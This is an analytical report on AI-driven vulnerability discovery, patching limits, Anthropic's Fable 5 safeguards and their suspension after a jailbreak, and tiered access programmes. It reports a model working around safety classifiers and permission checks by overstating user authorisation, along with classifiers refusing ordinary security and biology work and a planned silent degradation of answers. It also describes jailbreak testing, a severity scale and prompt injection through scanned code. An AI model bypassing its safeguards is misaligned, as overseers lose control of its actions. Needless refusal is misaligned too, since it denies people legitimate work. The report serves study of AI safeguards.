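Anthropic responded in October with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings straight from the model to projects that sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by then. The 90-day clock doesn't start for the service's findings unless a human reviewer later confirms them. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos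 de software* (2026) reports 116 requests to join at launch.

The service removes one queue by having maintainers check the reports themselves. It can't do much for a project that is already overwhelmed, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends it only for projects that can keep up with confirmed serious reports. Some of the maintainers' checking may also be wasted. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. The November dashboard lists 3,225 direct reports, after Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. If both figures cover the same kind of report, maintainers received well over a thousand that Anthropic later removed from its count.

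### Getting patches onto machines

Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the software's maintainers release a fix, but the company warns that users may not have installed it. A fix can need several more steps to reach them. For example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The maintainers fixed the flaw, but because the library is built into other products, each manufacturer has to include the new version in its own update, if it still issues updates, and each owner then has to install it.

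Good current data on how quickly organizations install patches are scarce. Hellekson estimates that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical vulnerability. He works for a company that sells help with patching, and TechTarget doesn't report how he got the number, but it is not far from the 63-day average that Landolt and colleagues used in their model. At the other extreme, Cloudflare has spoken to more than one security team that now aims to patch flaws within two hours of their publication. Those teams may not meet that target, and they are probably among the best staffed.

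More patches also mean more work for customers, who have to test and install them. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its own patch numbers to keep growing. According to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance warned in April that existing patch cycles weren't built for this. A company that took 40 days to install ten patches may well take longer to install fifty.

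Attackers don't need 40 days. Hellekson said that, by some measures, exploitation now begins seven days before defenders know the flaw exists, and he was describing the situation before Mythos Preview. Such averages leave out flaws that nobody exploited, and a few flaws that attackers used in secret for a long time can pull the average below zero, so the figure doesn't mean that attackers have a week's lead on the typical flaw. But when attackers do exploit a flaw before defenders know about it, installing patches faster can't prevent the first attacks, because no patch exists yet.

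Most flaws are never exploited. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and knows of two that attackers have exploited. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but coordinated disclosure may have worked, and attackers may not have had a comparable model during the period. The record doesn't show which explanation is right, so it's a poor guide to what would happen after a general release. Patching also closes only some of the routes attackers use. In Verizon's 2025 survey of breaches, cited by IT Brew, about one in five incidents began with an exploited vulnerability, excluding errors and insider misuse.

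Software makers try to stop attackers from working backwards from a patch by withholding details of the flaw it fixes. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix ships. Anthropic usually waits about 45 days before publishing details. If large companies do take more than 40 days on average to install a patch, many of their machines would still be vulnerable on day 45.

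Secrecy is also weaker for open-source software, because anyone can read a change to the code as soon as the maintainers make it. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, gives the example of a bug in Log4j, a widely used logging library. Someone fixed it in public without realising that it was a security issue, and people scrambled once they understood how serious it was. The fixes without advisories that Anthropic mentions carry a similar risk. An attacker can spot them by comparing versions of the code, while an administrator has no signal that the update is urgent.

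Patching and installation therefore have to be multiplied together. Suppose maintainers fix 80% of the known flaws in a program and users install the updates on 60% of systems. Counting each flaw on each system as one unit of exposure gives:

| State of the exposure | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.8 × 0.6 | 48% |
| Open, with a public patch for attackers to study | 0.8 × 0.4 | 32% |
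| Open, with no patch | 0.2 | 20% |

If developers fix 80% of flaws and users install the fixes on 60% of systems, 52% of the exposure remains open. Raising installation by ten percentage points would close another 8% of the total exposure, and raising the share of flaws fixed by ten points would close another 6%. If a tenth of the systems can never receive updates, installation can't exceed 90%, so users could close at most 72% of the exposure with 80% of flaws fixed.

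Even 48% overstates the protection in one way. If the program has ten flaws, an up-to-date system still has two of them and every other system has all ten, so an attacker who knew all ten could break into every machine. But the example treats all flaws as equally dangerous, and fixing the worst ones first would do more good than the percentage suggests.

For open-source software in May, the supply of fixes was a tighter limit than their installation. Patches existed for 14% of the reported serious flaws, so installing them on every system would have closed 14% of that exposure. Installing them on 60% of systems would have closed about 8%.

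### What could speed it up

Models can already write many patches in benchmarks, but results on real projects are more mixed. Stenberg found that a few of the patches Anthropic's scanner suggested were almost exactly right, but more often his team had to work through the report and write the fix themselves. The team had dealt with 30 of the 41 genuine problems when he wrote, so the suggestions may have helped. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that a person must approve every patch from Claude Security. That seems right, since one of curl's 45 reports recommended introducing a vulnerability, but it means that patches that take less work to write still have to wait for human review.

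Several companies have offered people as well as software. In May, IBM and Red Hat described Project Lightwell as a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers, who would identify flaws and supply tested patches. Chainguard promised $50 million and 100 engineers, and wants to maintain projects that have no other maintainer. Akrites and Gold Eagle, two of the new industry coalitions Poireault covers, coordinate the fixing of flaws, and Anthropic supports both. These efforts address the actual shortage of skilled people with time. Their achievements are less clear, because the announcements describe resources rather than results, and Anthropic doesn't say how many fixes Akrites or Gold Eagle has produced.

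Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund, launched in August, offers $35 million in credits for using Claude. The grants are for patching live flaws in widely used projects, automating scanning and patching in ways that other projects can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. According to Infobae, the fund also pays for OSS Scanner. Credits are an odd fit for this problem because they buy more of the model's work, while maintainers are mostly short of hours. They would help most if recipients used them to deliver tested patches, but could make the backlog worse if they mainly went to more scanning. The dashboard shows no obvious jump in the pace of patching by November, but that was probably too soon to expect one.

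Maintainers can also release fixes sooner. Stenberg explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the curl project brought a release forward by a few weeks after a report of one significant flaw, and included fixes for 21 less serious ones. Waiting for the normal date would have left users exposed to all 22 for longer. But frequent releases shift work to the people who install them, which is not worthwhile for an organisation that can update only during a fixed maintenance window.

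Rewriting old software in a memory-safe language such as Rust would prevent some flaws, because these languages block common mistakes in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. How much this would help depends heavily on the project. About two-thirds of the CVE entries on Anthropic's dashboard in November were memory errors. That probably overstates their share among all flaws, since memory errors are easy to prove by crashing the program. For curl, Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have avoided 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities his team had confirmed so far in 2026, or 17%.

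AI has made rewriting code cheap. One group claims to have converted curl to Rust for $8,600, turning 185,000 lines of code into 340,000. Stenberg, who leads curl and opposes rewrites, replies that curl received more than 200 bug fixes during the roughly three weeks this took, none of which are in the copy. A rewrite therefore needs a team to maintain it for years, and a shortage of maintainers was the original problem. A rewrite also doesn't help devices that can't receive the new version.

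Hardening makes a flaw harder to use even if nobody has found or fixed it. Mozilla has unusually direct evidence of this. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with the templates from which its JavaScript objects inherit. Mozilla then locked the templates by default instead of continuing to fix each case separately. When its engineers later read the logs from their AI bug search, they saw many attempts at the same kind of escape, which the change had blocked. The change made an unknown number of separate patches unnecessary, although users did have to install the version that contained it.

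Other measures don't depend on the software's maker. Anthropic recommends safer default network settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs, because they help whether or not a particular patch arrives in time. These measures make it harder for an attacker to move from the first machine to the next and easier for someone to notice, though they don't remove the flaws themselves. The AI attackers in the April trial relied on reusing login credentials to move between machines, which multi-factor authentication makes harder. A hospital can take these steps on the network around a scanner that will never get another update, provided it has someone to set them up and read the logs.

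## Tests of safeguards, and the withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available on 9 June 2026, maintainers had patched only a small share of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The release therefore depended on safeguards to keep ordinary users from using the same abilities. On 12 June, after researchers at Amazon found a way past those safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and the model didn't return until 1 July. The dispute was largely about how serious a jailbreak has to be before a developer should withdraw a model, which nobody had agreed on in advance.

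### How Fable 5 blocks dangerous requests

Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with stricter classifiers, which hand risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The system notifies the user whenever this happens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 describes two stages of checking. First, a probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines those exchanges, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block them.

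Much security work is "dual use", meaning that it helps attackers as well as defenders, so Anthropic had to choose where to draw the line. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published the categories it uses:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, authorised break-in tests, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known users |
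| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

No classifier separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, so Anthropic set this one to block many requests that were probably harmless. It made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Because of this margin, someone who finds a small weakness in the classifier will usually get an answer that Anthropic had blocked only out of caution, and would need a much better jailbreak to get a working exploit.

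According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in the month before launch the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. At launch, it wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly as well as safely, which means it gave up some precision to release it sooner.

Anthropic also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. To detect misuse after the fact, the company keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from other companies' platforms. An attacker can spread a job over many requests that each look harmless, and staff can spot the pattern only if they still have the earlier requests. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person reads it.

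Since June, Claude has also assessed its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each answer, to which Claude responds with the kind of harm involved, if any, and a priority for human review. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest.

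Even a 1% error rate produces many false flags. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, then out of a million conversations Claude would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 7% of the flags would be correct. Human reviewers therefore depend heavily on the priority score. The 78% is also measured against another classifier, which presumably misses some misuse.

Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes that self-assessment doesn't block anything, and that Anthropic accepts the method may miss harm when users deliberately try to evade it. The risk of evasion seems a real limitation, since a prompt that convinces Claude a request is harmless could also distort its later assessment. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

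### What testers found before launch

Before launch, Anthropic had its own staff, government bodies and private firms attack the safeguards for what it later put at thousands of hours in total. The main results come from its launch post and from SC Media:

| Who tested | What they tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Offensive cyber tasks, with no attempt to evade the safeguards | Fable 5 made no progress on any task |
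| Anthropic's automated attacker | Short, mostly simple offensive tasks, with up to 400 turns to keep trying | 5.4% success, against 56.6% on Opus 4.8 |
| An outside partner | Single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques | Fable 5 complied with none |
| Participants in an outside bug bounty | More than 1,000 hours of attempts | No universal jailbreak |
| Outside red-teaming organisations | Long tasks that the model carries out by itself | No universal jailbreak |
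| AISI | A brief first round of testing | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |

"No universal jailbreak" means that none of these people found a single method that unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. They could still have found methods that unlock one task, and Anthropic said it expected such narrow jailbreaks to exist. It also thought that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

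The bug bounty's thousand hours of testing equal about 25 people working for one week. Anthropic later described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so a hundred determined users could match that total in ten hours each. Real attackers may also try things the testers didn't.

AISI's result is probably the most informative in the table. Its testers made progress in little time, which suggests that a skilled team with months to work might have succeeded. Few criminals have AISI's expertise, but some state agencies do. Anthropic disclosed this result and released the model anyway. It said it aimed to make any remaining jailbreak so slow and costly that Anthropic could detect and stop the attacker before large-scale use.

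By that standard, how quickly Anthropic notices an attack matters as much as how many attacks succeed, but the results above cover only success. At the 5.4% rate, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once. If Anthropic closed the account after the third attempt, the chance would be only about 15%. This calculation is only an illustration, because the successes may have been concentrated in a few easy tasks. Some tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic said it had seen no successful jailbreaks of its production system on more complex and realistic ones.

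The partner's perfect result deserves less weight than the others. A developer has had the best chance to train against publicly known techniques, and a well-resourced attacker would look for a new one.

### The withdrawal and return

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government then learned of the researchers' report.

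At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

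On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again the next day. Glasswing partners outside the approved set, including those abroad, had to wait longer for Mythos 5.

The government's case is hard to assess because the only reason it gave was national security. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter gave no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. But there is a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Only safeguards separated Fable 5 from a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for the public, and someone had found a way past them within days. The first bypass may also lead to a broader one. Officials could restore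 access if the problem turned out to be minor, but they couldn't recall an exploit that somebody had already built.

This argument supports suspending Fable 5, but it fits the order the government actually issued less well. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the cyber safeguards lifted and didn't need a jailbreak. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, treats the episode as an escalation in the use of export controls to keep foreign nationals from using advanced models. Concern about foreign access would explain the scope of the order better than concern about one jailbreak, but the government may also have just used the legal power that was readily available.

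Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could produce the same results as the jailbreak. It gave them the same work, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If this is right, the suspension didn't remove the abilities shown in the report, since anyone could still get them from Opus 4.8.

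That reply is strong on the answers Amazon's researchers got, but weaker on their method. An easy target can't show how much a method unlocks, because a weak model and a strong one will both succeed on it. It would be more important to test whether the same method worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find or exploit. Anthropic said the method exposed no such ability and reached only into the safety margin. It also said researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their agreement would be valuable independent support, but Anthropic has given the only account of it.

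Anthropic's own account also became slightly less favourable to the company. On 12 June it described the findings as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it also reported the exploit demonstration. The demonstration probably doesn't change the conclusion, since much weaker models could write the same code, but Fable 5's safeguards are meant to block exploit development.

To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Success against one known method is also weak evidence that the classifier would block variations nobody has tried yet. The fix was therefore better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to respond than of how secure the model had become.

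Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, building on its work with them on the executive order of 2 June. Early access would have been of limited help here, because the US government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that didn't prevent a disagreement over what a bypass meant.

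### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic's answer to that disagreement was the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

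| Criterion | What the assessor asks | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond tools they already have? | Weaker models or existing tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the method into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
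| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the method? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret |

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. They can then raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

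The Amazon report's score on this scale depends almost entirely on Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. If those models could do everything in the report, capability gain is zero and the case is CJS-0. If the capability gain were small but above zero, the other criteria would matter. Discoverability would be low while Amazon and the government kept the method to themselves, and breadth would depend on whether the method worked for more than finding simple flaws. Ease of weaponisation could raise the total if the method worked at the first try. Even so, a critical score is hard to justify from the reported facts.

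An official who had read the scale in June might therefore have asked for a comparison with weaker models before suspending anything, which would have been an improvement. But the official could also have objected that the scale rates a method as less serious when what has been demonstrated so far is harmless, while the worry was about what else the method could do. The rule that scoring ends when there is no capability gain makes this worse, because an assessor who tests only easy targets will never reach the question about breadth.

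Capability gain also depends on what other tools and models are available. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the Log4j library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Scoring jailbreaks this way makes sense for deciding which to fix first, but it is more worrying as a test for release, because each developer that releases a model with weak safeguards lowers the score of everyone else's jailbreaks without making anyone safer.

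Adding the scores can also understate how serious a jailbreak is. One that gives experts major new abilities could start with a modest total if it is narrow, laborious and secret. Anthropic presumably allows assessors to raise the level for this reason. The result then depends heavily on the assessor's judgement, and a developer scoring a jailbreak of its own model has an interest in a low number.

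Anthropic has since used the scale for its own releases. In the September system card, it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 and used the four criteria to organise its robustness testing. Its June claim for Fable 5, "no universal jailbreak", was stronger because it excluded any method that unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. The Fable 5.1 claim would still be true if testers had found a jailbreak that scored "high", though this doesn't mean they had. An outsider therefore can't tell from the headline claims whether the safeguards got better or worse between the two releases.

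Anthropic also promised to begin fixing jailbreaks of the most severe class as soon as it confirms their severity, and set up a programme through which outside researchers can report them. A government might still want to suspend a model over a jailbreak less severe than those that trigger an emergency fix. Anthropic and the government can use the scale to describe a jailbreak in the same terms, but they would have to agree separately on how to respond to each score.

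### The cost of blocking harmless work

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom never ask about security or biology. If 4% of sessions involved those subjects, a 4% trigger rate could mean that the classifiers interrupted every one of those sessions.

Security specialists' complaints suggest their experience was much closer to that. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team said Fable 5 refused anything even loosely connected with cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi* (Bai, 2026) reports that Matt Suiche, another experienced researcher, thought the classifiers were reacting to keywords. The biology classifiers were just as indiscriminate at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down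 public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was handed to the weaker model, though it worked normally soon afterwards.

Users could see those blocks, but Anthropic had also planned to degrade Fable 5's answers about building frontier AI models without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of angry reactions from AI researchers, it switched to visibly handing those requests over to Opus. Hidden restrictions would have made any figure for blocked requests hard to trust, because nobody outside the company could have counted them.

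Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, defended the trade in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that without these safeguards Anthropic would not have released Mythos to everyone, so people would have had Opus all of the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a good argument for most users. Opus 4.8 also remained available on its own, so a security engineer who disliked Fable 5 was no worse off than before.

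But by the same argument, the June release did little for defenders. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks welcomed the release because everyone could now point the model at their own code, whereas letting 200 organisations use a capability "barely moves the needle". However, Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) reported that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because Opus 4.8 was answering. Everyone could use Fable 5 to write software, but the extra ability that could have helped a hospital or a small project find its flaws was still restricted.

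In September, Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities at every level of access, as it had already done with Claude Opus 5. It still blocks both models from searching compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software when they keep the source code private. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have the source code of what they are protecting, while attackers often don't.

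The results in the September system card give a better reason for this choice. They come from one test in which models search open-source projects for flaws and build exploits, and another in which they exploit known Firefox crashes:

| Model | Trials in which it found a flaw | Full takeovers of a program in that test | Working Firefox exploits out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 |
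| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 221 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 245 |

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 are almost equal at finding flaws, but Fable 5.1 is much better at exploiting them. Blocking Fable 5.1 from finding flaws would therefore have withheld little that Opus 5 didn't already offer, while blocking it from exploiting them withholds most of its new capability. Epoch AI likewise thinks Mythos Preview's biggest advance was in exploitation.

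There are two reasons for caution about letting everyone use the model to search for flaws. First, attackers also have the source code of open-source software, and by November maintainers had no known patch for more than 4,000 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Second, newer models may be pulling ahead at finding flaws as well. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found were missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. The case for letting everyone search is weaker if the model finds flaws that no other model can.

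Blocks have become much rarer. Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in August (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Later, with Fable 5.1, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In early tests of Fable 5.2 in November, cybersecurity blocks fell by about a further 60%, and blocks of all kinds fell by about 55%. If both cybersecurity reductions applied to the same user, 100 blocks on Fable 5 would have become 40 on Fable 5.1 and 16 on Fable 5.2.

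Part of this comes from better classifiers and part from the decision to allow more, and the percentages don't separate the two. Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. An outsider would need to run the same attacks and harmless requests against both versions to check this. Fewer blocks with no rise in successful attacks would mean the classifiers had improved. Anthropic also faces commercial pressure to loosen them. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. A developer hears about a wrongly blocked customer straight away, but may not learn of a missed attacker until months later, if ever.

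Safeguards also have to withstand the model's own attempts to get around them. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It did so to finish the user's task, and all the concerning actions of this kind made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Tests in which a human or an automated attacker supplies the jailbreak might not reveal this behaviour.

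OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra are hard to compare with Anthropic's. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, 8.5% of requests got past Astra's refusals, without counting what its other safeguards would catch. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, but it was also attacking the classifiers, had hundreds of turns, and worked on different tasks. The figures therefore don't show which model is safer. An attacker can try both models and use whichever one complies, while an ordinary defender is likely to meet the same kind of refusal with either company.

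## Access programmes between restricted and general release

A developer can avoid blocking some legitimate defenders by checking who is asking and relaxing the safeguards for people it trusts. Anthropic and OpenAI expanded programmes of this kind during 2026. In April, Anthropic let about 50 organisations it had chosen use Mythos Preview. By November, a volunteer open-source maintainer with a paid Claude account could apply to use a successor, Mythos 5.2, and expect an answer in about two days.

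### Differential access

Researchers had proposed the general approach in 2025 under the name "differential access". A developer that follows it shapes access to advanced cyber abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. The researchers thought developers paid too much attention to how people could misuse an ability, and too little to which defenders could safely use it. They distinguished three approaches:

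| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk abilities, such as those that open models already have | Everyone, with incentives for the defenders the developer most wants to reach |
| Manage access | Medium-risk abilities | Vetted users in tiers, with fewer safeguards for the more trusted |
| Deny by default | Abilities that would, for example, give a criminal group the power of a state agency | A few closely monitored defenders |

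To choose between them, a developer first rates the model's skill in each area of cybersecurity and uses the highest rating. The suggested scale runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. The developer then rates defenders on how well they could use and protect the model, and on how much damage an attack on them would do. Makers of operating systems rate highly on both, so they would get access early and with few safeguards. An attack on a small water utility could also do great harm, but the utility may have nobody who can use the model or keep intruders out of its account. The researchers would mostly protect it through its suppliers.

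The proposal includes a 90-day window for major software makers, which seems reasonable for a company that fixes its own code, as Mozilla does, but short for open-source software. If finders give maintainers the usual 90 days before publishing, only flaws reported on the first day will reach their deadline by the end of the window. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by late May still had no known patch in November.

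A longer window between restricted and general release also creates a risk, which the researchers call an "offensive overhang". If a hostile state steals the model or builds its own, defenders who never had access will be less prepared for it.

### From invitation to application at Anthropic

Anthropic chose Glasswing's first members itself, although open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many in industries that the first group barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. It picked them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the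 EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals could apply to have fewer of their requests blocked. Until the autumn it covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos 5.1 and divided the programme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which now also covers Mythos 5.2, describes them as follows:

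| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Organisations with teams that carry out authorised attacks | Organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| What Anthropic checks | Identity, the applicant's security work, and login security | Also evidence of past testing work, background checks and control of devices | Also authority to test such systems, in a review with the US government |
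| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real | Exploit development and authorised break-in tests | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Every tier prohibits activities such as extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into Specialized Access. Most hospitals and utilities belong in Defense Access, because operating critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for the top tier.

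The checks are better at establishing who applicants are than what they will do. An individual provides a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw, both of which are good evidence of skill. For many of the security controls, Anthropic relies on the organisation's own statement that it has them. It enforces some directly. For example, Red Team Access doesn't work in a workspace until the customer has turned off API keys, the codes that let a program use the model without a person logging in.

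### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI was preparing a trusted access programme in December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. It gave vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber through Trusted Access for Cyber the following April. It previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber in May and released the full version to verified defenders in June.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two access tiers in August. Both are open to approved individuals and organisations doing authorised work. OpenAI verifies their identity, restricts what they may use the model for, monitors them and requires legal attestations. Since September, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware security key.

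The tiers differ because OpenAI blocks requests in two ways: a system outside the model screens them, and the model itself is trained to refuse some. OpenAI can switch off the screening for a particular account, and Daybreak Blue does this for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal training remains, so Blue users could still get GPT-5.6 Sol to complete only 2% of OpenAI's advanced security requests. Daybreak Red gives users a different model, trained to refuse less. In one of OpenAI's examples, the Red model supplied code to get past a Mac's password store and decrypt browser cookies, which would be useful to both professional testers and thieves.

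In August, Red mainly offered fewer refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on some specialised tasks but worse on the standard version of ExploitBench and on a test of finding and reporting flaws. GPT-6 Cyber, launched on 5 November, is also more capable than GPT-6 Astra. ENTER.CO's *GPT-6 Cyber* reports that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 42.4% for Astra. Anyone who misuses a Red account now gets more ability as well as fewer refusals, so vetting matters more than it did in August.

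OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber first to selected Red customers, including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Mozilla. By default, they can use it only from internet addresses they have registered. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to include all Red customers over the following weeks and was letting more Blue users test Astra for defensive work. Google has started a similar programme, Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

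### Receiving the result without the model

Output-only access lets a developer reach people it hasn't vetted to use the model directly. Anthropic argued in August that the riskiest behaviour comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. It therefore put Mythos 5 inside its code scanner, Claude Security, where a scan works like this:

1. An administrator turns the product on, and a user selects a collection of the organisation's own code.
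2. Mythos 5 searches the code for vulnerabilities in the background. The user has no way to send it other instructions.
3. The user receives a list of findings. Each one has a type of weakness, a confidence rating, a severity rating and a suggested fix.
4. To work on a fix, the user opens Claude Code, which runs on whatever models the organisation already has.

This removes the easiest route to misuse, because users who can't write to the model can't ask it for an exploit or try repeated jailbreaks. Someone who stole a login would get access to a scanner instead of an unrestricted Mythos 5.

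But a finding is useful to an attacker too. Someone could submit open-source code they don't maintain, receive a list of its flaws, and use another model to build the exploits. This adds less risk than it would have in April, because Fable 5.1 now lets anyone search source code for flaws. An attacker might also hide instructions to the model in the code it scans. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its intended task, but gives no success rate for them.

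Other companies can offer the same kind of access if Anthropic approves each service. In a managed service, the company's staff run the model, review the work and send the customer a finished report or patch. In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, the customer uses a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic wasn't accepting applications for constrained products when it launched the new tiers, but now accepts them from some Defense Access members. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

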